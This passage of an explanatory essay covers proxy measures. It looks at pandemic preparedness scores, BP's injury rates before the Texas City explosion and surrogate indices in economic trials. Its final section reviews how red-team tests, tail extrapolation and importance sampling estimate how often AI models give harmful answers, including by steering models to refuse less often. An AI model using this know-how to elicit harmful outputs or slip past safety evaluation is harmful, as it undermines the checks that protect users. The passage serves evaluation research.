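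The study is not conclusive evidence against the scores either. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the outcomes but not from the preparedness scores, which tend to be higher in richer countries. This tends to shrink any measured link between scores and outcomes. The estimates of infections are also very uncertain, with a plausible range for Afghanistan of 507 to 1,111 per 1,000 people.

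### Why the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Two reasonable measures of harm can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, countries A and B each have a million people. Country A has a high preparedness score and an old population, and it records every death. Country B has a low score and a young population, and it records only one death in ten.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
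| Recorded Covid-19 deaths | 1,600 | 100 |
| Actual Covid-19 deaths | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Deaths expected from the population's ages | 2,000 | 500 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A did 16 times worse than B on recorded deaths but much better on the measure in the last row. Undercounting is a particular problem for a test of preparedness scores because good surveillance raises a country's score and also increases the share of its deaths that are recorded.

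Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used IHME's estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths in 2020 and 2021 minus the number expected in normal times, so the count did not depend on diagnosing Covid-19. For each country they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / sum over ages of (US Covid-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age).

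A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at the death rates the United States recorded for each age group.

Before the adjustment for age, the index correlated at 0.11 with excess death rates, which could easily be chance. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores did better, but the score accounted for only about 15% of the variation. After an adjustment for income, a score 5 points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average ratio was 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which came out late in the period they studied, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

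*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects first for missing data and then for age as well. At 300 days after each country's first reported case, a 10% higher index score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. It was associated with 7% fewer deaths after the first correction and 10% fewer after both, and only the last figure was close to statistical significance. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found that the association also depended on the outcome measured among American states. Early in 2020, states that scored higher on two other preparedness indices had more reported deaths. Later that year, a higher score on one of them was associated with fewer excess deaths.

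The result also depends on who estimates the excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, the link with the index disappeared. Many countries in Africa and Asia lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries that scored below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's.

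Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two models rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths, which countries with weak health systems undercount. A study in Zambia, for example, found ten times as many deaths as the official figure. This is a reasonable argument for IHME's estimates, but part of the correlation may come from the model itself, as with modelled figures for maternal deaths. Several of the paper's authors had also worked on the index, though they published the unfavourable results.

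Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, largely avoid this dispute by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. These groups are small, so a modest benefit would be easy to miss. But the result suggests that a high score is partly a sign of wealth and strong institutions, which a government would not gain by publishing a new emergency plan.

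Ledesma and colleagues' results for separate parts of the index support this interpretation:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

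The last three correlations could easily be chance. The strongest is for government effectiveness, which has little to do with pandemics in particular.

### Capacity and its use

The United States ranked first in the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis had lower age-adjusted excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame the US result on conflicting state policies, rules that delayed testing and mixed public messages. New Zealand and Iceland had modest scores in 2019 but were among the four high-income countries with the lowest age-adjusted excess deaths. Both are islands, which makes it easier to control who enters. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, found that the index predicted pandemic outcomes for countries that are not islands, and argues that measures of preparedness should give more weight to borders.

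Ledesma and colleagues, who include two leaders of the 2019 index, reply to critics that the index is an inventory of resources and plans and was never meant to predict how countries would respond. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend both the index and the JEE on similar grounds. They argue that laboratories and plans are necessary but not sufficient, because leaders must also use them well and the public must trust the response. Countries can press each other to fill gaps in laboratory capacity but cannot hold each other accountable for having good leaders.

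This is a good defence of the JEE, whose purpose is to find gaps. It is less convincing for the index, because the 2019 report ranked countries and labelled the top group "most prepared", which readers could reasonably have taken as a forecast.

Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores and low rates of infection and death, which would also count against the claim that these capacities are necessary. But these examples depend on modelled estimates, and the 2019 index ranked the Philippines 53rd of 195 countries, above the average.

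### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, which examined the company's five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had significantly reduced personal injuries before the explosion. It found that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that it was also managing "process safety" acceptably (Porretto, 2007, *BP ignored big safety issues*).

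*Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) distinguishes personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, cuts and burns, from process safety, which concerns incidents that arise from the processing itself, such as the release of a toxic substance. The two kinds of incident often have different causes. Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, but they do not fix a corroded pipe or a faulty gauge. At Texas City, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while instruments that should have warned them failed. The liquid poured out of a vent stack, and its vapour ignited. Faulty instruments like these do not cause falls or cuts beforehand, so the injury rate does not reflect them.

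Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a major explosion. Better gloves and handrails halve the injuries, while maintenance cuts raise the annual chance of an explosion to 1 in 200. The injury rate improves even though an explosion has become five times as likely. Managers would be unlikely to detect the added risk by counting explosions, because the refinery would have a 95% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% before the cuts.

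The panel studied one company after an accident, so its finding does not show how injury rates and explosions are related across the industry. A careless company might well have many injuries and many explosions. But where falls and explosions have separate causes, managers cannot infer the risk of an explosion from the number of falls.

The Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of process-safety indicators. The top two tiers count escapes of dangerous material, grouped by severity. The third tier covers warning signs, such as pressure beyond its safe limit or a relief valve that had to open. The fourth covers routine precautions, such as completing inspections on time.

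Leaks and pressure alarms are better proxies for disasters than falls are, because they are much more common than disasters and can have the same causes. They have the same advantages as near misses in childbirth, and the same weaknesses, including a dependence on honest reporting. A refinery that encourages staff to report every leak will record more leaks, just as countries with good surveillance recorded more Covid-19 deaths.

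### The limits of a single test

Covid-19 reached almost every country, but neighbouring countries shared travellers, variants of the virus and often policies, so their results were not independent tests of the index. If all 183 countries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Ledesma and colleagues' correlation would run from about −0.51 to −0.26. If they provided only as much information as 20 independent countries, it would run from about −0.71 to +0.06, and chance could explain the result. Nobody knows how many independent countries the data are equivalent to, and even thousands would show only how the scores performed against this virus.

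The next pandemic may be quite different from Covid-19. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, while the influenza of 1918 killed many young adults. Bollyky and colleagues accept that capacities such as laboratories, which had no visible effect on Covid-19 outcomes, might matter against another disease.

The scores are better at predicting deaths from common infections. PHCC reports that before Covid-19, the proportion of deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8% for each 10-point rise in the index. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found that JEE scores in 96 countries did little to predict Covid-19 deaths, but that higher scores went with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Wealth may explain much of this, since richer countries generally lose fewer people to infections anyway. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable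 disease deaths* adds that local epidemics of known diseases such as cholera are far more frequent than pandemics and very different in scale. The scores' success with common infections is therefore weak evidence that they can predict deaths in a pandemic, much as BP's injury rates were weak evidence about its risk of explosions.

The index team published a revised edition in 2021. According to the GHS Index website, it has 171 questions, including new ones on expanding testing and dealing with misinformation. The United States still came first, with 75.9, and the website reports that the United Kingdom's score fell by more than the American score. These results are not directly comparable with the original ones. For example, the United Kingdom's health system scored 59.8 in the 2019 report, but the *United Kingdom country summary page* gives the health system's 2019 score as 66.

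The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021) uses neutral weights for the index, though users can choose their own. Giving more weight to government effectiveness would make the scores match Covid-19 deaths more closely, but it would also fit the index to a pandemic that has already happened. A fair test of the new weights would require another pandemic. By then governments will have had years to learn the questions and publish documents that earn points, compared with only a few months by early 2020. The index could therefore be a worse proxy in the next pandemic, even if it was a useful one for Covid-19.

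## Tests of early measures against long-term results

Nobody could test the preparedness scores until a pandemic arrived. Researchers have more chances to test early measures of outcomes that are slow but common. They can take an old experiment with known long-term results and check whether they could have predicted those results using only its early measurements. Economists have tested the surrogate index this way, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a long-term outcome.

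### How the index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method for experiments that have not yet run long enough to show the outcome. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate it with a cash transfer to parents of eight-year-olds. A government wants to know whether the money will help the children finish high school at 18, but two years after the payments it has only their school enrolment, test scores and height at age 10. It can estimate the effect in three steps:

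1. Find an older sample of children with the same measurements at age 10 and known graduation results, and fit a formula that predicts graduation from the measurements.
2. Apply the formula to every child in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for children whose parents did not receive the transfer from the average for those whose parents did.

Let Y be graduation, S the early measurements and X the child's background before the transfer, such as the parents' education. The index is

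h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated in the older sample,

and when the experimenters assign the transfer at random, the estimated effect is

average of h(S, X) with the transfer − average of h(S, X) without it.

Suppose that in the older sample, enrolment at age 10 is associated with a 30 percentage point higher chance of graduating, each standard deviation of test scores with 10 points, and each standard deviation of height with 2 points. The transfer raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and both test scores and height by 0.1 standard deviations. The predicted effect on graduation is 30 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.7 percentage points.

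This prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: families who received the transfer do not differ systematically from the others, apart from the background that researchers have recorded. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: among children in the experiment with the same background and early measurements, the transfer makes no further difference to graduation. This is the Prentice criterion, applied to a set of measurements.
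- *Comparability*: children with the same background and early measurements graduate at the same rate in the older sample and in the experiment.

If the transfer also adds 2 points to graduation by improving children's social and emotional skills, which nobody measured, the true effect is 4.7 points and the index misses 2 of them. If enrolment now adds only 15 points to a child's chance of graduating instead of 30, the true effect through the measured channels is about 2.0 points and the index overstates it. But if every child in the experiment is 10 points more likely to graduate than a similar child in the older sample, the error cancels when researchers compare children who received the transfer with those who didn't.

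Surrogacy and comparability are much harder to defend than unconfoundedness. The researchers never see the transfer and graduation in the same children, so they cannot tell from the data whether the transfer affects graduation in ways that the early measurements don't capture. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and quarterly earnings by $249.

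Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. Their older sample was 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without the information on who had been in the programme. These are the results for employment, in percentage points:

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Estimate from the index | Effect that bypassed the early data |
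|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so treating the effect of the first six quarters as lasting would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points of the true figure. For earnings, six quarters of data gave an estimate of $239, against an actual figure of $249. The index was also more precise. Its standard error for employment was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year result, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35%.

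Athey and colleagues needed the long-term results to calculate the last column, which compares people in and out of the programme who had the same early record. With one to three quarters of data, the programme still made a clear difference to later employment, so surrogacy failed. In each row, the last two columns add up to roughly the true effect, because the index misses the part of the effect that the early data don't capture. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reused the programme's data and found that estimates of how the effect varied between people also improved as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

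Comparability failed its test even with many quarters of data. With six quarters, nine-year employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The failure is less serious than it looks, because a constant difference between places cancels out. The test did not examine the more important question of whether the early measurements predicted employment equally well in each place.

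A researcher in 1990 would also not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues suggest a partial check: predicting results that are already known, for example by using the first three quarters to predict employment in the sixth. This can expose a bad index, but a good result at 18 months does not guarantee one at nine years. Most of the method's apparent certainty comes from its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

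Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results. An index, like a single surrogate, can match long-term results in one experiment but not in another, so *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) proposes judging indices across many trials.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

Bernard and colleagues ran a broader test with nine randomised trials in development economics. The trials covered cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, conditional cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, deworming and education programmes in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, help for very poor households in India, and a programme for girls in Bangladesh. The long-term results date from 5 to 20 years after treatment.

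For each trial, the researchers estimated the long-term effect from the actual results, then hid those results and estimated it again with the index. They used the trial's own control group as the older sample. This made comparability much easier to satisfy than it would be in practice, so they were mainly testing surrogacy and the prediction formula.

They tried five ways of building the formula, with and without information about people's background. One used only the single early measure that best predicted the outcome, and another used ordinary regression on all of them. Lasso is a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and M-lasso, which the researchers devised, also keeps early measures that the treatment changed. XGBoost combines many decision trees. The table gives the average error across 743 estimates, in standard deviations of the outcome:

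| Method | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Single early measure | −0.059 | −0.069 |
| Regression on all measures | −0.049 | −0.064 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | −0.054 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | −0.064 |
| XGBoost | −0.057 | −0.060 |

All ten versions of the index underestimated the true effect by at least 0.049 on average. The average true effect was 0.105, so the index found about half of it. Combining many measures, supposedly the method's main advantage, removed only about a sixth of the error left by a single measure. Adding background information made the average error slightly worse, although in theory it should have helped. Bernard and colleagues think leaving this information out created an upward error that partly cancelled the downward one, and they advise against relying on the errors to cancel.

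In eight of the nine trials, the index estimates were closer to zero than the actual effects. On average, the estimate was only about 0.09 higher for an actual effect of 0.3 than for an actual effect of zero. Random error in the trial results can also produce this pattern. The researchers tried to rule that out by plotting the index's error against the trial result, but the slope of that line always equals the slope of the estimates against the trial results minus 1, so it adds no new evidence. The average error of −0.05 does not depend on either slope.

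The index can overstate the benefits of a single programme, so it is a less reliable lower bound than Bernard and colleagues suggest. The errors of the M-lasso version averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If they were normally distributed, the index would overstate the effect about 29% of the time. If the estimates do shrink towards zero, they would also make a harmful programme look less harmful than it is.

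### Why the index was too low

One likely cause is that researchers don't measure every way a treatment affects the long-term outcome. For example, deworming might raise adult income both by keeping children in school and by improving their social skills. If researchers measure only schooling, they miss the second benefit. When the measured and unmeasured effects are in the same direction, as they often will be, the index underestimates the total effect.

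Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction formula, which pulls individual predictions towards the average. Some pull is expected even with a perfect index, whose predictions vary less than the outcomes because no early measurement accounts for all the luck in a person's life. The pull becomes an error when the early measurements are noisy.

Suppose skill and luck on the day each account for half the variance in a test score, and only skill affects graduation. In the older sample, a child who scores one point higher has on average only half a point more skill, so the formula gives the score half the weight it would give skill itself. That weight is right for predicting a single child's future. But if a programme raises every child's skill by one point, the average score rises by a full point, all of it from skill, and the index shows only half the programme's effect. Averaging two such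 tests, with independent luck, would raise the share to two-thirds. The shrinkage that corrects for luck when a ministry picks the highest scorer therefore understates the effect when a programme moves a whole group.

### Accuracy and precision

The correlation between an index's predictions and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but it had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect. For example, a formula can predict graduation very well from a child's neighbourhood, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of a cash transfer that leaves the neighbourhood unchanged. As with single surrogates in medicine, correlation with the outcome is not enough, and the measurements have to include the things through which the transfer works.

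The evidence that other factors affect the size of the error is weak. The average size grew by 0.009 for each extra year between the early measurements and the outcome, but this could be chance. The average size was 0.059 for simple treatments such as deworming pills and 0.107 for complex ones, but with only 16 treatments, that difference could also be chance.

The index's standard errors were on average 52% of those from the long-term data, because the formula discards variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the early measures. This precision rarely makes up for the bias. Combining the average error with its variation gives a typical error of about 0.10 standard deviations, however large the trial, so the index would be more accurate than the actual long-term results only if those results had a standard error above about 0.12. In a simple trial with two equal groups, that means fewer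 than about 280 people. The comparison matters less when long-term results do not exist yet, and Bernard and colleagues note that there is often no better alternative to the index.

The nine trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually return after ten years to programmes that showed early promise and seemed likely to last, and the results of those programmes are the easiest to predict. On the other hand, researchers did not design these trials for the index. Bernard and colleagues suggest that it might do better in trials where researchers put more effort into measuring the channels through which the treatment works.

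### Relaxing the assumptions

Several newer methods drop or weaken one of the assumptions, but each involves a trade-off. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) lets the treatment affect the outcome other than through the early measurements, but still assumes comparability. Its method gives a single estimate if researchers can specify how the treatment and the outcome are related among people with the same background and early measurements, and a range if they cannot. In a simpler version, a government that believed the unmeasured effect of the cash transfer lay between −2 and +2 points would replace its estimate of 2.7 with a range of at most 0.7 to 4.7. Such a range reflects the uncertainty better but is less useful for a decision, and a narrow one still depends on a judgement that researchers cannot check against the data.

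Hidden differences between people are another problem. Able people may earn more both early and late, so early earnings seem to cause later earnings when ability causes both. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for this with two extra variables that carry information about the hidden factor. They tested the method on data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the data in two, then hid the long-term results in one part and the treatment in the other.

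| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in year four | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trial results | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Hung and Chen's method | $16.43 | $7.92 |

Participants had earned less at first because they were in training, so their low early earnings were partly an investment. The standard index counted those low earnings as a bad sign. The new estimate is much closer to the truth, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The method still assumes that the programme has no effect except through the early measurements. The two extra variables must also meet strict conditions. One of these variables, whether English was the person's mother tongue, can affect later earnings only through the hidden factor and the recorded variables. That assumption is debatable, since fluent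 English could help someone win a promotion.

Hidden factors can also make an index overestimate long-term benefits. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service could increase short-term engagement but reduce the number of users who stay, even if the change affects retention only through engagement.

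Researchers can also address hidden factors by comparing the short-term and long-term effects of many past experiments, instead of comparing individual people. Random assignment balances hidden factors such as ability between treated and untreated groups. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that using these aggregate results relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) explains that the method requires at least as many long-run experiments as there are measurements in the index. The job-training index used three kinds of measurement over six quarters, so it would have needed at least 18 experiments with nine-year results. If the short-term effects are weak, the results stay biased even with many experiments. A single long-run experiment is still enough to test an index that researchers have built in another way.

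The standard index also assumes that the treatment is brief. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the index estimates the lasting effects of something like a training course, not the effects of a change that stays in place. Users may try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest. While the treatment continues, their method predicts each period's measurements from the previous period's. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, the method reduced the error by 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. It requires the surrogacy assumption to hold from each period to the next.

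### Using the index as a target

All these tests used the index to estimate long-term results. In the job-training programme and the nine trials, researchers calculated it only afterwards, so nobody had chosen or rewarded a programme for its index score. The Colombian trial came closest to rewarding the score, because it paid for school attendance and enrolment, and high-school enrolment was one of the early measures in its index. If a government uses the index to choose or reward programmes, it puts the index under optimisation pressure, and the errors found in these tests may then be a poor guide to the index's accuracy.

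Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If the older sample contains informative adverts, people who click on them are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But a misleading advert can attract many clicks from people with no interest in the product, and it would then score higher than an honest one on an index based on clicks. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index reduces the problem. Athey and colleagues argue that using several tests similarly reduces the rewards of "teaching to the test".

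The same thing can happen in the graduation example. Suppose a drilling programme raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations without teaching children anything that helps them graduate. The index would predict a gain of 3 points from the drilling and only 2.7 from the cash transfer, whose true effect is 4.7 points. A government that picked the programme with the highest index would fund the drilling, and the more programmes it considered, the more likely it would be to find one like this.

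Paying schools for their pupils' index scores also gives them a reason to manipulate those scores. Enrolment has the largest weight in the formula and may be the easiest item to falsify, so a school could register children who never attend. If the formula gives credit for background, a school could also raise its average by admitting more children of educated parents, without helping anyone. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) object to using the standard index as the main result of a clinical trial, partly because background variables could be used to manipulate the estimated effect. They propose formulas that use only measurements taken after treatment and that researchers fix before the trial. Such a formula would not reward schools for selecting pupils with favourable backgrounds, but schools could still gain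 by drilling pupils or inventing attendance. It also requires researchers to know in advance how the trial's participants will differ from the people in past data.

Under this pressure both surrogacy and comparability fail, because children with a given score no longer have the same chance of graduating as those in the older sample. Estimates from the index would probably also begin to overstate benefits instead of understating them. The government could fit a new formula to children from the paid schools, but it would have to wait eight years for them to reach 18, and by then the schools might have found other ways to raise their scores. It would do better not to base payments on the index, and to follow a random sample of children in each programme until they are old enough to graduate.

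### How often the outcome must have happened

The method needs an older sample in which the outcome has already happened often enough to predict. High-school graduation is common enough, but maternal death may not be. In a district with 10,000 births and 20 maternal deaths a year, 7 of the deaths might be among the half of women who received a particular form of care and 13 among the half who did not. The risk without the care would look 1.9 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.7 to 4.7, so the district could not tell whether the care goes with more deaths or fewer. Records from 100 such districts with the same pattern would narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.0.

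Where such records exist, an index can be especially useful for rare outcomes. Athey and colleagues note that it improves precision most when the outcome is rare or noisy, since researchers no longer have to wait for enough deaths in a new experiment. But the index misses any effect that bypasses the early measurements, however large the records are.

The older sample must also include people whose background and early measurements resemble those of the people in the experiment. If a programme produces results outside the range of past experience, researchers have to extrapolate. Long delays make this worse, because predicting an outcome that takes 30 years to appear requires measurements at least 30 years old, from people who lived with different medicine, schools and jobs.

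If the outcome has never happened, every record in the older sample has a value of zero for it. The formula then predicts zero for everyone, whatever their early measurements, so forecasting unprecedented events requires a different method.

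## Estimating rare failures from limited tests

A high failure rate is unlikely if tests produce no failures. Researchers can learn more by extrapolating from near failures or by making failures artificially common. They can ask forecasters about events they cannot test at all.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when

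p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people then use the system a billion times, the tests are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures, because the rule gives only an upper bound. Lowering that bound to 3 failures in a billion uses would take a billion clean tests.

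Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models and calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
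| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column matches AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Finding no failures on it is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

The calculation also assumes independent tests, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur estimates that if each request has 25 versions and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the tests provide as much information as a set of independent tests about 29% the size. The 10,000 tests would then be equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound for a billion uses would rise to about a million failures.

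A skilled search for failures can provide the same evidence with fewer tests. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack by that team would be as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean tests would be that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the team needs to know its success rate against dangerous models, which requires practising on a model known to be dangerous, and few developers report such a rate.

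### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one occasion and harmful instructions on another. Recording a single refusal as a pass throws away information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured each query's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that it produces a particular bad output. They converted this into a score,

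s = −ln(−ln p),

and used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If 1/n is the share of queries that score at least s, the theory suggests that for high scores

ln(1/n) ≈ a × s + b.

They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries is therefore about 1 in 60, although the highest probability in the test was 1 in 10⁴. The forecast is sensitive to luck in which queries were sampled. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 had a probability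 of 1 in 30,000 instead, the forecast would be about 1 in 300.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

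The method is usually informative, with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but it is occasionally very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it excludes responses that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much higher, which left less room for error.

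Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extending the fitted line over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but it works only if the tail keeps the same shape. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, and there is no sign of this in other queries, a line fitted to 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it.

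### Making failures common

Importance sampling starts by changing the system so that it fails often, then corrects for the change. If x is an output, p(x) its probability under the real model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, then

failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over outputs of the altered model,

where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model produces one particular harmful response with probability 0.0001, and the altered model produces it with probability 0.2. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 100 will be that harmful response. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's probability. Five hundred responses from the real model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

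Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small models, altering the inputs instead of the model. They estimated the probabilities of outputs that occurred on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running more than four billion random inputs. With about 65,000 runs per estimate, importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual examples of the failure, which may be very hard.

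In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (April 2026) applied importance sampling to harmful responses from five larger models. They first asked each model 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. They then adjusted the models' internal activity to create versions that refused less often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

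The researchers could check only the less rare failures this way. Some of their estimates were far below one in a million, but 10,000 samples without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Some kind of harm could also be rare in the altered model but more common in the real one. A modest number of samples would then probably miss it, and the estimate would be too low.

### Whether the tests resemble use

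An accurate failure rate for one set of questions may be a poor guide to the rate for another. When Angell and colleagues had a different model reword the questions, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings.

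*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a method that works on models whose internals are private. The method repeatedly selects the queries that produce the worst responses and generates variations on them. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach failures with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method found excessively long responses with as few as 200 queries, but the probabilities varied greatly with how the researchers generated the queries. The researchers warn against reading these probabilities as failure rates in real use.

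Kaur states that finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test queries to the queries in use. Without that link, all the failures could come from queries that the tests almost never include.

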